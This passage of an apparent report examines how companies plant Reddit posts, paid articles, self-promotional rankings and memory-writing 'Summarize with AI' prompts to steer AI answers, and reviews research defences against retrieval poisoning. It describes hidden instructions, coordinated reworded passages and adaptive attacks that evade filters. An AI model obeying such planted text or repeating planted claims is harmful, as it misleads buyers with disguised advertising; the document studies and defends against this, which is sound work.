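Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that the business had never stopped and that the exposure had introduced more people to it. Tang and colleagues' count of accounts publishing paid articles is consistent with this. Firms that used to offer to make models recommend a product now describe their services as "source management", monitoring across several models, or help with how accurately models understand a brand.

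The packages 古廿 found, starting at 9.9 yuan, were on sale that same month. Mr Li had told CCTV that websites charge tens of yuan to publish one article. According to 古廿, the removal company that got no visibility after a month of work had paid several thousand yuan and struggled to get a refund.

An official of a digital-industry association told Beijing Youth Daily that the most eager buyers are small and new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns, along with makers of health products, therapy devices and cosmetics. Those products have high margins and loose standards. A GEO firm's employee said material can be published on paid news sites, which AI models give more weight, or through ordinary accounts on web portals, which accept material that a news site would refuse.

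The newspaper also describes a case involving a real product. Small websites published articles saying that an obscure brand of baijiu, a Chinese spirit, had the highest overall score, ahead of the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI platforms then listed it among the ten leading baijiu brands. If the account is accurate, this case is more serious than the wristband, because the brand appeared alongside well-known competitors. Asking for ten brands probably makes this easier, since the model has to fill every place on the list. But the newspaper does not name the brand or the platforms, give the wording of the questions, or report how the platforms answered before the articles appeared.

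Its other two examples are plausible but even vaguer, with too little detail to check. In one, fake reviews influenced people choosing coffee machines. In the other, sellers presented a nonexistent expert as a doctor at a top-tier hospital.

### r/Biohackers and other Reddit forums

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a large Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members can still discuss both in weekly threads. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and they include approved medicines as well as grey-market compounds that nobody has properly tested in humans. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators had concluded that sellers were planting material for AI systems to pick up. The moderators also said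 that interest in peptides and the use of AI to write posts had both risen sharply.

PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes the moderators' evidence. Someone posts a broad question that every member has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves its hype. Once the thread becomes popular, accounts with ordinary-looking histories mention a brand in it. The moderators identified these campaigns mostly by experience. "You literally just sort of know what to look for," said one, who also worried about punishing innocent members.

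The moderators are well informed because they read the forum every day, but they don't identify a company that paid for a post, or an AI answer that changed because of one. Reddit didn't identify either in its statement to Mashable for *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026). It said that its rules prohibit spam and inauthentic content, that it removes such material "at massive scale" with software and human reviewers, and that it gives moderators tools for finding likely spammers. The moderators had tried various strategies with those tools before they restricted the posts.

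The tactic could work. In Zhang and colleagues' supplement test, a research agent given a planted Reddit snippet suggested a nonexistent compound almost half the time.

Shanzila Ahmed runs ReachLLM, a startup that creates Reddit content for brands. She says in The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) that ChatGPT has cited her agency's posts, some within a day, and that Reddit has since removed some of them. She keeps publishing so that new material is available when the old disappears, which is the immediate replacement strategy from the profit formula. She has also had some success with new forums that the client moderates itself. 9to5Mac reports that several advertising executives confirmed to the Financial Times that they post on Reddit to influence chatbots.

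Admissions like these settle who did it, but a citation in ChatGPT is not yet a recommendation, and Ahmed has a service to sell.

Some cases that look like obvious manipulation have not been traced to anyone. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes an account that praised a skin spray from Honeydew Labs on several skincare forums, including in threads about unrelated products. The moderators of r/SkincareAddiction acted against the account and began holding for review every post that named the brand. Honeydew Labs did not respond to the reporter. The account could have belonged to the company, a marketing firm, an automated spammer or, less likely, an enthusiastic customer.

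The moderators of r/indieheads, a music forum on Reddit, found four accounts that they believed record labels secretly ran. They contacted one label and then set up a way for labels to take part openly, and dozens have signed up. The labels may have wanted only to reach the forum's readers, without considering AI answers. Most of the Reddit evidence is ambiguous in this way, because covert promotion there is much older than chatbots and the same post can serve both purposes.

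A brand's interest in Reddit doesn't prove deception either. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that the jeweller Brilliant Earth advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager", after which the moderators of r/jewelry warned members to watch for disguised marketing. A person in that job could just as well answer questions under the company's name.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

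Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email and found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The most aggressive prompts went beyond naming the company as a trusted source and put a whole paragraph of advertising into the assistant's memory.

All 31 were real businesses. They included one computer security company, as well as health and financial services, where a biased recommendation could do serious damage. Businesses probably use the buttons partly because developers offer free add-ons that create them, and market these add-ons as a way to grow a site's presence in AI. A marketing department could install one without thinking of it as an attack.

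It is much clearer here than on Reddit who wrote the instruction, because the link contains both the instruction and the name of the company that benefits. But Microsoft withheld the companies' names, so outsiders can't check the cases. The count may also miss buttons on web pages that nobody shared by email.

The effect on answers is unknown. Microsoft says it varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its assistant, Copilot, no longer occur. Each click affects only one person, which limits the scale, but that person is already reading the company's website and may be closer to buying than someone who asks a chatbot a general question.

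### Rankings written by the winner

The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* reports that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has published at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms on its own blog. Shopify comes first in every list, though the runners-up vary.

A reader of the blog can see who wrote the ranking and discount it, but someone who reads an AI answer may see only the recommendation. In three investigations, people in the search industry have tried to measure how much AI systems rely on such lists.

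*Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025) examined ChatGPT's answers to 750 requests for software, products and marketing agencies. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools. *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), a study for the GEO firm Peec AI, followed 232,000 citations in software reviews for 12 weeks from December 2025 to February 2026. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, 2026), by a search consultant, examined Google's AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best business software in a category, on three dates between April and June 2026.

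| Investigation | AI system | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allsopp | ChatGPT | Sources that were "best" lists on blogs, whoever wrote them | 43.8% |
| Allsopp | ChatGPT | Software answers that drew on a recommended company's own list | 34% |
| Wells | ChatGPT | Citations to self-promotional lists | 3.6% |
| Wells | Google AI Mode | Citations to self-promotional lists | 10.3% |
| Wells | Perplexity | Citations to self-promotional lists | 10.4% |
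| Ray | Google AI Overviews | Cited self-promotional lists whose publisher the answer did not recommend | 69% |

The 34% and 3.6% for ChatGPT look contradictory, but one is a share of answers and the other a share of citations. Allsopp's 26,283 sources come to about 35 per answer, of which about 15 were lists. If 3.6% of lists are self-promotional and they are spread at random, the chance that an answer draws on at least one is

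$$1-(1-0.036)^{15}\approx0.42$$

or 42%, which is reasonably close to 34% given how differently the two studies defined such lists.

Wells's overall figure of about 11% is probably a share of citations to lists, not of all AI citations as he presents it, because he collected the 1,000 most retrieved lists on each platform every week. The share of all citations would then be considerably smaller. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, based on more than 2 million citations, reported that citations to lists had fallen by 30% in a month, while Wells found no decline. This reading of his figure would also explain that difference, because the self-promotional share of list citations can stay the same when AI systems cite fewer lists of every kind.

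Ray found that in 224 of 323 cases, Google's AI cited a company's own list but did not recommend the company. A citation is of little use to a company that the answer leaves out. For example, the software firm Pylon published a list of help-desk programs with itself in first place. Google's AI cited the list but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which were also on it. Ray suspects that Google has changed how it treats these lists, and that they now count in favor of the publisher's competitors.

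Her data can't establish either claim. Zendesk is famous and would probably have appeared in the answer without Pylon's help. She also reports one combined figure for the three dates and no earlier figure from before April for comparison. And 69% does not show that the lists fail. If Google would recommend a little-known company in 5% of answers had it published no list, a rate of 31% when Google cites its list would be a large improvement. To learn whether the lists work, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without them, or take a list down and see what happens.

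The figure of 323 cases also overstates the sample size. Ray found 184 self-promotional pages in her data, so some pages must have been counted more than once.

### Attacks on rivals

Mr Li told CCTV's reporter that a company that can't use GEO to raise its own ranking can still use it to smear, or "poison", a competitor. He gave no example, and he was describing a product he sells. A former prosecutor told Beijing Youth Daily that inventing negative claims about a competitor could break the law, but also cited no case. Microsoft's report includes a hypothetical scenario called "competitor sabotage", in which an assistant only learns to recommend one invoicing service first and says nothing bad about the others.

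None of these investigations documents a company that got an AI system to repeat a damaging falsehood about a named rival. That doesn't show such attacks are rare, because they are harder to trace than promotional text, which gives investigators a place to start by naming whoever benefits. An attack names only the victim, who may find the complaint behind a bad answer but can't easily tell an invented complaint from a customer's. The surplus of bad hotel reviews came to light only through a statistical comparison of two websites, and nobody has published a similar comparison for AI answers.

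Milder versions happen openly. The articles about the baijiu brand made an unsupported claim about two named competitors. Seer Interactive notes that companies use their own "best" lists partly to shape how people see competitors, and a company that writes the ranking can place rivals wherever it likes.

### Burying one's own record

The clearest case of someone improving their own record is that of Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who did it openly. In early 2023 he published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The resulting coverage seemed to make other chatbots describe him unfavorably. According to Harrison Dupré's *Shady Firms Say They’re Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things*, Roose consulted GEO firms and AI researchers and managed to improve what chatbots said about him. He posted a request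 on his own website that AI systems speak well of him, and researchers fed a chatbot strings of text that were unreadable to people.

According to that account, the researchers entered the strings as prompts, which would affect only that conversation. The text on his website could affect other people's answers, but only when a system retrieved it. His case shows that a person can change a chatbot's tone, at least on the systems of that time, but not that anyone can make an AI system leave out a fact, such as a fraud conviction a client wants hidden.

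The deputy secretary-general of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that companies do this too, flooding the web with invented good news so that AI answers lead with a flattering picture. He calls this "AI whitewashing". He did not name a client.

### Why the visible cases are a poor sample

Moderators mostly catch the clumsy campaigns. A moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit told The Verge that he recognizes posts by brands because they use exact product names, pack in keywords and stay positive, whereas an ordinary person who buys a smartwatch may not mention the make. An agency that learns to write like an ordinary person could therefore get past him.

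Reported cases can make a method look much cruder than it is on the pages that AI systems still read, if moderators catch clumsy campaigns more often than careful ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and moderators catch half of them, while 20 are careful and moderators catch one in twenty. Moderators then catch 40 clumsy campaigns and one careful one, so about 2% of known cases are careful. Of the 59 campaigns they miss, 19 are careful, or 32%.

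Sellers' accounts overstate the effect of their campaigns. Beijing Youth Daily reports that GEO firms treat a job as basically delivered if the AI system did not name the client before the campaign and does afterwards. Some also check several wordings of the question, which is a better test. But if a system already names the client in 10% of its answers, a seller who publishes nothing and asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer to show the client as proof. This variation also makes manipulation harder to investigate. An AI specialist at a Chinese research institute told the newspaper that a distorted answer may be back to normal the next day, which makes it hard to preserve as evidence.

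Even a lasting change in the answers may not change sales. The closest evidence on sales in these reports concerns the Chinese logistics company whose GEO provider invented a tenth anniversary for it. 古廿 writes that the company became interested in GEO after a customer asking for a quote said that an AI system had recommended it. That shows AI answers can bring in business, but the recommendation came before the paid campaign, so the campaign did not cause it.

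Suspicion also falls on companies that may have done nothing wrong. The moderators of r/loseit keep a list of brands that they believe advertise covertly, and the forum's software filters out posts that mention them. A competitor could get a brand onto such a list by posting a few clumsy compliments about it. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands, although she would like to see more of them.

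## Defences for AI answers: tests, platform rules and law

A planted claim reaches a buyer only if a search system retrieves the page, the text passes any screening and the model gives the claim enough weight to include it in the answer. AI companies can add defences at each step and change what the answer shows the buyer. If these defences fail, a search company or regulator can still penalize whoever benefited.

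### Deciding which sources get in

The crudest defence is to exclude sites that anyone can edit, but this also removes honest first-hand advice. A less drastic option is to favour pages that a search engine already rates as trustworthy, an approach similar to TrustRank. With either defence, planted pages must be rare among the few pages the model reads, not just on the web as a whole.

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) wrote three passages supporting the same false answer to each factual question, mixed them with 50 ordinary search results and let a retrieval system pick five. At least one planted passage reached the model in 94.1% of trials. In 52.9%, all three did, making up most of what the model read. The planted passages skipped the first stage of the search, so these rates are probably too high for the open web.

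A ranking system can learn to rank planted passages lower, but this protection seems easy to evade. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which a ranker trained on clean text suppressed such passages. Attackers regained most of their success by editing about 1% of the characters.

### Screening text for salesmanship

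Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, screen each listing for the way it argues. An AI judge scores it from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. The judge ignores whether the claims are true. The scores combine into

$$S=\max\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j,\ b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ if } m\ge 0.65,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

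where *s* is the score for each device, *w* its fixed weight and *m* the highest of the five scores. The system flags a listing if *S* reaches 0.55 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. Several moderate scores can add up to that, but in practice nearly every flag from the judge comes from a single device that scores 0.8 or more. A monitor that mentions one safety certificate would pass, while one that piles up endorsements would not. Two simpler filters look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

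Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,152 attacks that a program had refined against a ranking model. Half added a step-by-step analysis that concluded in favour of the product, and half added invented customer testimonials. The system detected 89.6% of the first kind and 96.2% of the second, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. Detection was much weaker on informational web pages, at 50% and 77% respectively, because arguments for a web page sound less like a sales pitch.

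In a shop with 100 manipulated listings among 10,000, these rates would produce about 93 correct flags and 119 false ones. That is far better than the 1 in 28 from the judge in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, though the attacks were different. But the result depends on the manipulation being loud:

| Manipulation | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Added appeals to authority or fake popularity | 100% |
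| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| Invented citations | 13% |
| Made-up statistics | 3% |
| A more confident tone | 2% |
| Keyword stuffing | 2% |
| A list of every conceivable use | 1% |

If all 100 manipulated listings relied on made-up statistics, the shop would get 3 correct flags and the same 119 false ones. The quieter methods also moved products much less in these tests, so missing them does less damage. However, some of the most harmful pages in SafeGEO only left out a drawback, which gives a judge of persuasive style little to detect.

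The same small OpenAI model wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, so it may have recognized its own style. A larger model from the same family agreed with 98.9% of its decisions in a smaller test. Yu and colleagues did not fully test what happens when a seller knows the five devices and writes to avoid them. TopCited.ai, which is listed among the authors' affiliations, already uses the system, so it has an interest in the result.

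### Warning the model

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler defence. They added a warning to the ranking instructions, telling the model to place products with misleading, manipulative or unrealistic descriptions near the bottom and to name them in a separate list of questionable products. GPT-4.1 rewrote 200 Amazon listings with each of 14 attack prompts, and five models ranked every rewritten listing among ten. The table shows the average number of places gained or lost.

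| What the rewrite adds | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instructions to the model | −3.89 | −3.92 | −3.27 | −0.29 | +0.39 |
| Hidden instructions | −3.75 | −3.93 | −3.72 | +2.46 | +3.40 |
| Extreme superlatives | −4.14 | −4.17 | −3.86 | −2.77 | −2.26 |
| Urgency and fear | −3.78 | −4.12 | −3.40 | −2.82 | −2.17 |
| Fake reviews | −3.76 | −2.98 | −2.74 | +0.47 | +1.60 |
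| Fake awards | −3.68 | −2.12 | −1.85 | +0.74 | +0.88 |
| Made-up statistics | −3.27 | −1.61 | −2.22 | +1.70 | +1.75 |
| Repeated keywords | −2.76 | −3.37 | −2.29 | −1.28 | −1.38 |
| Formatting tricks | −3.49 | −3.60 | −3.06 | −0.93 | −0.38 |
| Technical jargon | −4.11 | −3.88 | −3.29 | −1.76 | −0.58 |
| A success story | −0.03 | −3.00 | −1.13 | −1.29 | −1.00 |
| Hints that rivals are inferior | +0.29 | −1.54 | −0.51 | +0.12 | +1.47 |
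| Hints that other products disappoint | −0.15 | −1.67 | −1.23 | +0.28 | +1.29 |
| A style that models prefer | +0.41 | +0.49 | +0.73 | +0.95 | +1.01 |

Thirteen of the 14 attacks lost rank on Claude and Gemini, and 12 did on GPT-5, although two of those losses are small enough to be due to chance. Only seven lost rank on DeepSeek and six on Llama.

DeepSeek flagged 77% of the listings with hidden instructions as questionable, yet moved these listings up by about two and a half places on average. A shop could fix this by having ordinary software move the flagged products down, as SCI-Defense does.

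Bagga and colleagues then used a program to revise three of the attack prompts, along with a harmless one that asked for an authoritative tone, to raise the product's rank without getting it flagged. Over six rounds, the average flag rate fell by 60 percentage points and the average result improved by 2.2 places. On GPT-5, the prompt for extreme superlatives initially lowered the product's rank by 4.14 places, but the revised version raised it by 0.52. By then the prompt no longer asked for superlatives, and all three attack prompts had shifted towards sober, factual prose. The researchers therefore conclude that, with the warning in place, gains come from better content.

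The evidence supports only the conclusion that obvious manipulation backfires on three of the five models. Imitating a style that models rank highly raised a product's rank on all five, though the product was the same. Sober prose can still be false, and although volunteers gave 100 rewrites an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listings, those rewrites came from a prompt for ordinary improvement, not from the disguised attacks. Every ranking also included the warning, so the experiment can't separate the warning's effect from any resistance the models already had.

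### Isolating each source

When a model reads ten pages together, one of them can sway the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, therefore have the model answer from each page separately. Their system, RobustRAG, counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords and writes a final answer from the rest. With *n* usable answers, a keyword survives in their short-answer tests if it appears in at least

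$$\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

of them. With ten answers, the minimum is two. If only one page names an unknown monitor, the name can't reach the final step, whatever the page says. Two planted pages can get it there.

This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. If one of ten passages is bad, RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever that passage contains. For short written answers, the figure is 26% to 38%, and it falls to zero when five of the ten passages are bad. Results against actual attacks were better than this worst case. Undefended models gave the attacker's short answer in 37% to 97% of tests, while RobustRAG did so in at most 15%. RobustRAG took about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

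*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers are compatible, prefers higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives the whole group to the answering model. This preserves much more detail. When the last of ten documents contained an attack, the quality of GPT-4o-mini's biographies fell from 81 to 9.8 out of 100 without a defence, and from 80.1 to 79 with ReliabilityRAG. RobustRAG scored about 61 with or without the attack.

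Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare combinations of texts. Their system converts each combination into a point in space, so that combinations with similar meanings lie close together, and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the points. If it retrieves *K* texts, ε of them planted, and combines *n* at a time, the clean combinations must form a majority:

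$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten texts make 45 pairs. Two planted texts leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21.

| Method | Bad sources it can tolerate | What the guarantee covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Fewer than half, with less protection for each one added | A correct answer to the questions that pass its test | Useful honest passages outnumber bad ones |
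| ReliabilityRAG | Up to a fifth, or just under half if it detects contradictions perfectly | Bad documents very probably stay out of the chosen group | Many documents and few errors in spotting contradictions |
| PRA-RAG | Two in ten when it compares pairs | A limit on how far the combined meaning can shift | Clean combinations form a majority |

In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a fifth of the retrieved texts were planted. The attack succeeded 1% of the time, and accuracy was 71%. These results were measured, not guaranteed, since an answer can be wrong even when the shift in meaning is limited.

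These methods suit questions with one right answer, but ten honest reviewers may recommend six different blood pressure monitors, and a system that looks for a majority could discard most of them. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) notes that guarantees for majority voting apply to a single decision, whereas retrieval has to select several documents. The same problem arises when a system has to shortlist several products.

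### When one buyer wrote all the sources

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose that two monitors seem equally good at first and that an honest reviewer picks the better one 70% of the time. If five independent reviewers all pick the same monitor, the odds that it is better are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5\approx 69$$

to 1. If the manufacturer commissioned all five reviews, they would have praised the monitor either way, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. A system that counts pages treats the two cases alike.

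Attackers can easily get past a filter that removes copies by rewording the passages they plant. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model ten passages, six of them planted and two supporting the correct answer. A filter that measures shared words caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups. Rewording also raised the rate at which the model gave the planted answer, from 4.0% with copies to 22.8%. A filter based on meaning could catch 98.6% of the reworded groups, but it also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic.

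Li and colleagues tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG against coordinated passages. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time when one of the five passages was planted, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two planted passages were probably so effective, despite being a minority, because some of the honest passages didn't contain the answer. Across all cases in which planted text reached the model, the two defences cut the attack's success only from 57.6% to 51.2%, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. This doesn't contradict the defences' guarantees, which don't cover three planted passages out of five.

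Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, removes groups of passages that closely resemble both the question and one another. Applied to every question, it reduced the attack's success rate to 16.7% but cut ordinary accuracy to 19.2%. A more selective version kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed. The trade-off is hard to avoid because honest pages about the same fact also resemble one another, so the defence could remove genuine favourable reviews of a good monitor.

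Adding more filters has not removed the problem. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines three kinds of check, so an attacker must pass all three. It still assumes that planted text is a minority, and it failed against an attacker who adapted to it.

Evidence about who published a text is probably more useful than further analysis of the text itself. Tang and colleagues found paid articles reappearing on other platforms within an hour, and Wikipedia's volunteers traced Wiki-PR through the obscure sites it kept citing. If a search company could identify a network of such sites, it could count all their pages as one source, and rewording the articles would no longer help whoever paid for them.

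### What the user sees

A model that detects a conflict between its sources can report it to the user, who can then look further. In Lee and Kim's main test, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B each gave the planted answer in about 21% of cases. But Qwen declined to answer in 36.0% of cases and gave another wrong answer in 23.8%, while GPT-OSS declined in 19.5% and gave another wrong answer in 41.0%, partly because the test cut some of its responses short. Many evaluations count only planted answers and would rate the two models as equally safe.

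Showing citations offers limited protection. In SafeGEO, asking models to cite sources slightly increased harmful recommendations from two of the three models tested, and a hidden instruction can come from a page that the answer never mentions. Google's labels on hacked sites also had no clear effect on orders for counterfeit goods. Showing when several cited pages come from one publisher or quote the same press release might help more, but only if the system can detect this.

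### Google's rule for AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of search spam to AI answers. The old definition covered deceiving users and manipulating search systems "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). PPC Land (2026) notes that the change applied all the existing rules to AI Overviews and AI Mode without adding new ones.

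The existing rules clearly cover hidden text, mass-produced pages and cloaking. Google and Bing had already warned in February that making separate versions of pages for AI crawlers counts as cloaking. It is less clear whether the rules cover paid praise without a link. PPC Land treats "inauthentic mentions" as a spam violation, but the wording it quotes resembles Google's milder advice to website owners, and Google's spam policies don't appear to list such mentions as a separate category. The new general definition could still cover them.

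Google's rule on rented reputation also leaves a gap that GEO sellers can use, because it lists press release services and forums among the sites it does not consider a problem. These sites have good reasons to carry other people's text, but they are also convenient places for sellers to plant it. Other rules, such as the one on mass-produced content, may still apply there.

Enforcement often lags well behind a new rule. Google announced its rule on rented reputation in 2024 and was still developing automatic detection for it in 2025. For link spam, PPC Land describes early manual penalties, followed by Penguin in 2012 and a newer detection system in December 2022. Paid mentions may be harder to detect than paid links, because a sentence that names a brand looks the same whether or not somebody paid for it.

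In late June, Southern (2026) wrote in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that research from Cornell Tech shows why the policy is difficult to enforce at the source. In that research, Zhang and colleagues studied text planted in places such as Reddit threads, and Google can hardly demote all of Reddit because of one comment.

There is no good evidence yet of what the rule or the June update achieved. Ray gives a single figure for April to June, which combines the periods before and after the rule change, so it can't be used to compare them. A reasonable first test would be to count self-promotional lists in Google's answers before and after 15 May and compare the change with ChatGPT's over the same period. A fall only in Google's answers would suggest that Google had done something, though not necessarily because of the rule.

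Microsoft responded to Nestaas and colleagues by adding technical protections to its search product. OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, but this promise does not cover planted text, because a GEO client pays an agency, not OpenAI.

### Whether the law reaches text written for machines

Advertising law developed mostly around people who read or watch advertisements. In the United States, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC also expects endorsers to disclose payments that readers wouldn't anticipate. Neither principle obviously requires the consumer to see the original text, but whether a company broke the law probably depends on what it planted for AI systems to repeat.

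An invented clinical trial is the easiest case to prosecute. If a monitor maker publishes one and a chatbot repeats it, the buyer receives the false claim the company intended. It should make little difference that the claim came through a chatbot, though a prosecutor would have to show who ordered the text and that the claim mattered.

Praise that is true but paid for is harder to deal with. Suppose a product's maker pays for an article and labels it as advertising, and an AI company's chatbot repeats the praise without the label. The maker has disclosed the payment to the article's readers, and nobody paid the AI company for the recommendation, but the buyer still sees what looks like independent advice.

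No human reads a hidden instruction to a model, so a label on the page would help nobody. A regulator would probably have to argue that the resulting answer is the deception and that the company caused it.

European Union law has a similar gap. It bans paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear, and it bans companies from posing as consumers, which would cover many planted reviews. It also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking, but this doesn't cover a GEO agency's fee, because the search service never receives it.

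China's law against unfair competition bans false or misleading promotion and bans helping other businesses do so, for example by organizing fake reviews. As written, the law could apply to a GEO agency as well as its client. American law is less settled on whether suppliers are liable, as the FTC's reversal over the AI writing tool Rytr showed.

The FTC's cases against companies such as Growth Cave and SHEIN concerned what people saw on websites, so they don't settle whether the law covers a claim that reached buyers only through a chatbot. In Europe, Google has stopped applying some of its spam penalties under pressure from competition law. A platform that wants to punish those who benefit from planted text would need evidence strong enough to withstand similar complaints under competition law.

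### The cost to honest small firms

Strict filtering could protect famous brands from competition as well as from fraud. A model can still name a famous brand from its training data if a filter removes every page about it, while a new company may depend entirely on a few pages that a search can find. TrustRank similarly disadvantaged honest new sites that nobody linked to. RobustRAG would drop a monitor named on only one of ten pages, as honest newcomers' products often are.

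Screening the text can also penalize mere enthusiasm. With Bagga and colleagues' warning in place, four of the five models flagged at least half of the listings rewritten using a harmless prompt for an authoritative tone, and DeepSeek flagged a third. Some of those rewrites may have exaggerated, but a small seller who asks a chatbot for confident copy could easily have a listing flagged too.

Other results suggest that a defence can harm fewer honest sellers. SCI-Defense flagged only 1.7% of rewrites that improved a listing's style without inventing anything. In a smaller comparison, it pushed 0.6% of honest products out of the top three, compared with 4.0% when a model paraphrased every listing and 4.5% when the system shortened them all. None of these figures separates small sellers from large ones, so they can't show which group is harmed more.

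Unchecked manipulation also hurts honest small firms. In Chu and Hou's experiments, an unknown brand that made no authority claims never won when others made them. An honest newcomer then loses to a dishonest one before it can compete with the famous brand.

A small manufacturer's own page is a reasonable source for the size of a blood pressure monitor's cuff, even if it is a poor source for whether the monitor is the best on the market. This favours acting against particular claims and networks over excluding whole classes of websites. Mistakes will still happen, so sellers need to know why a system demoted them and how to appeal. SCI-Defense records which device triggered each flag, and Google lets site owners request another review after a manual penalty. But a small firm can appeal only if it notices that it has disappeared from the answers, which is hard because a chatbot has no page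 of rankings to check.
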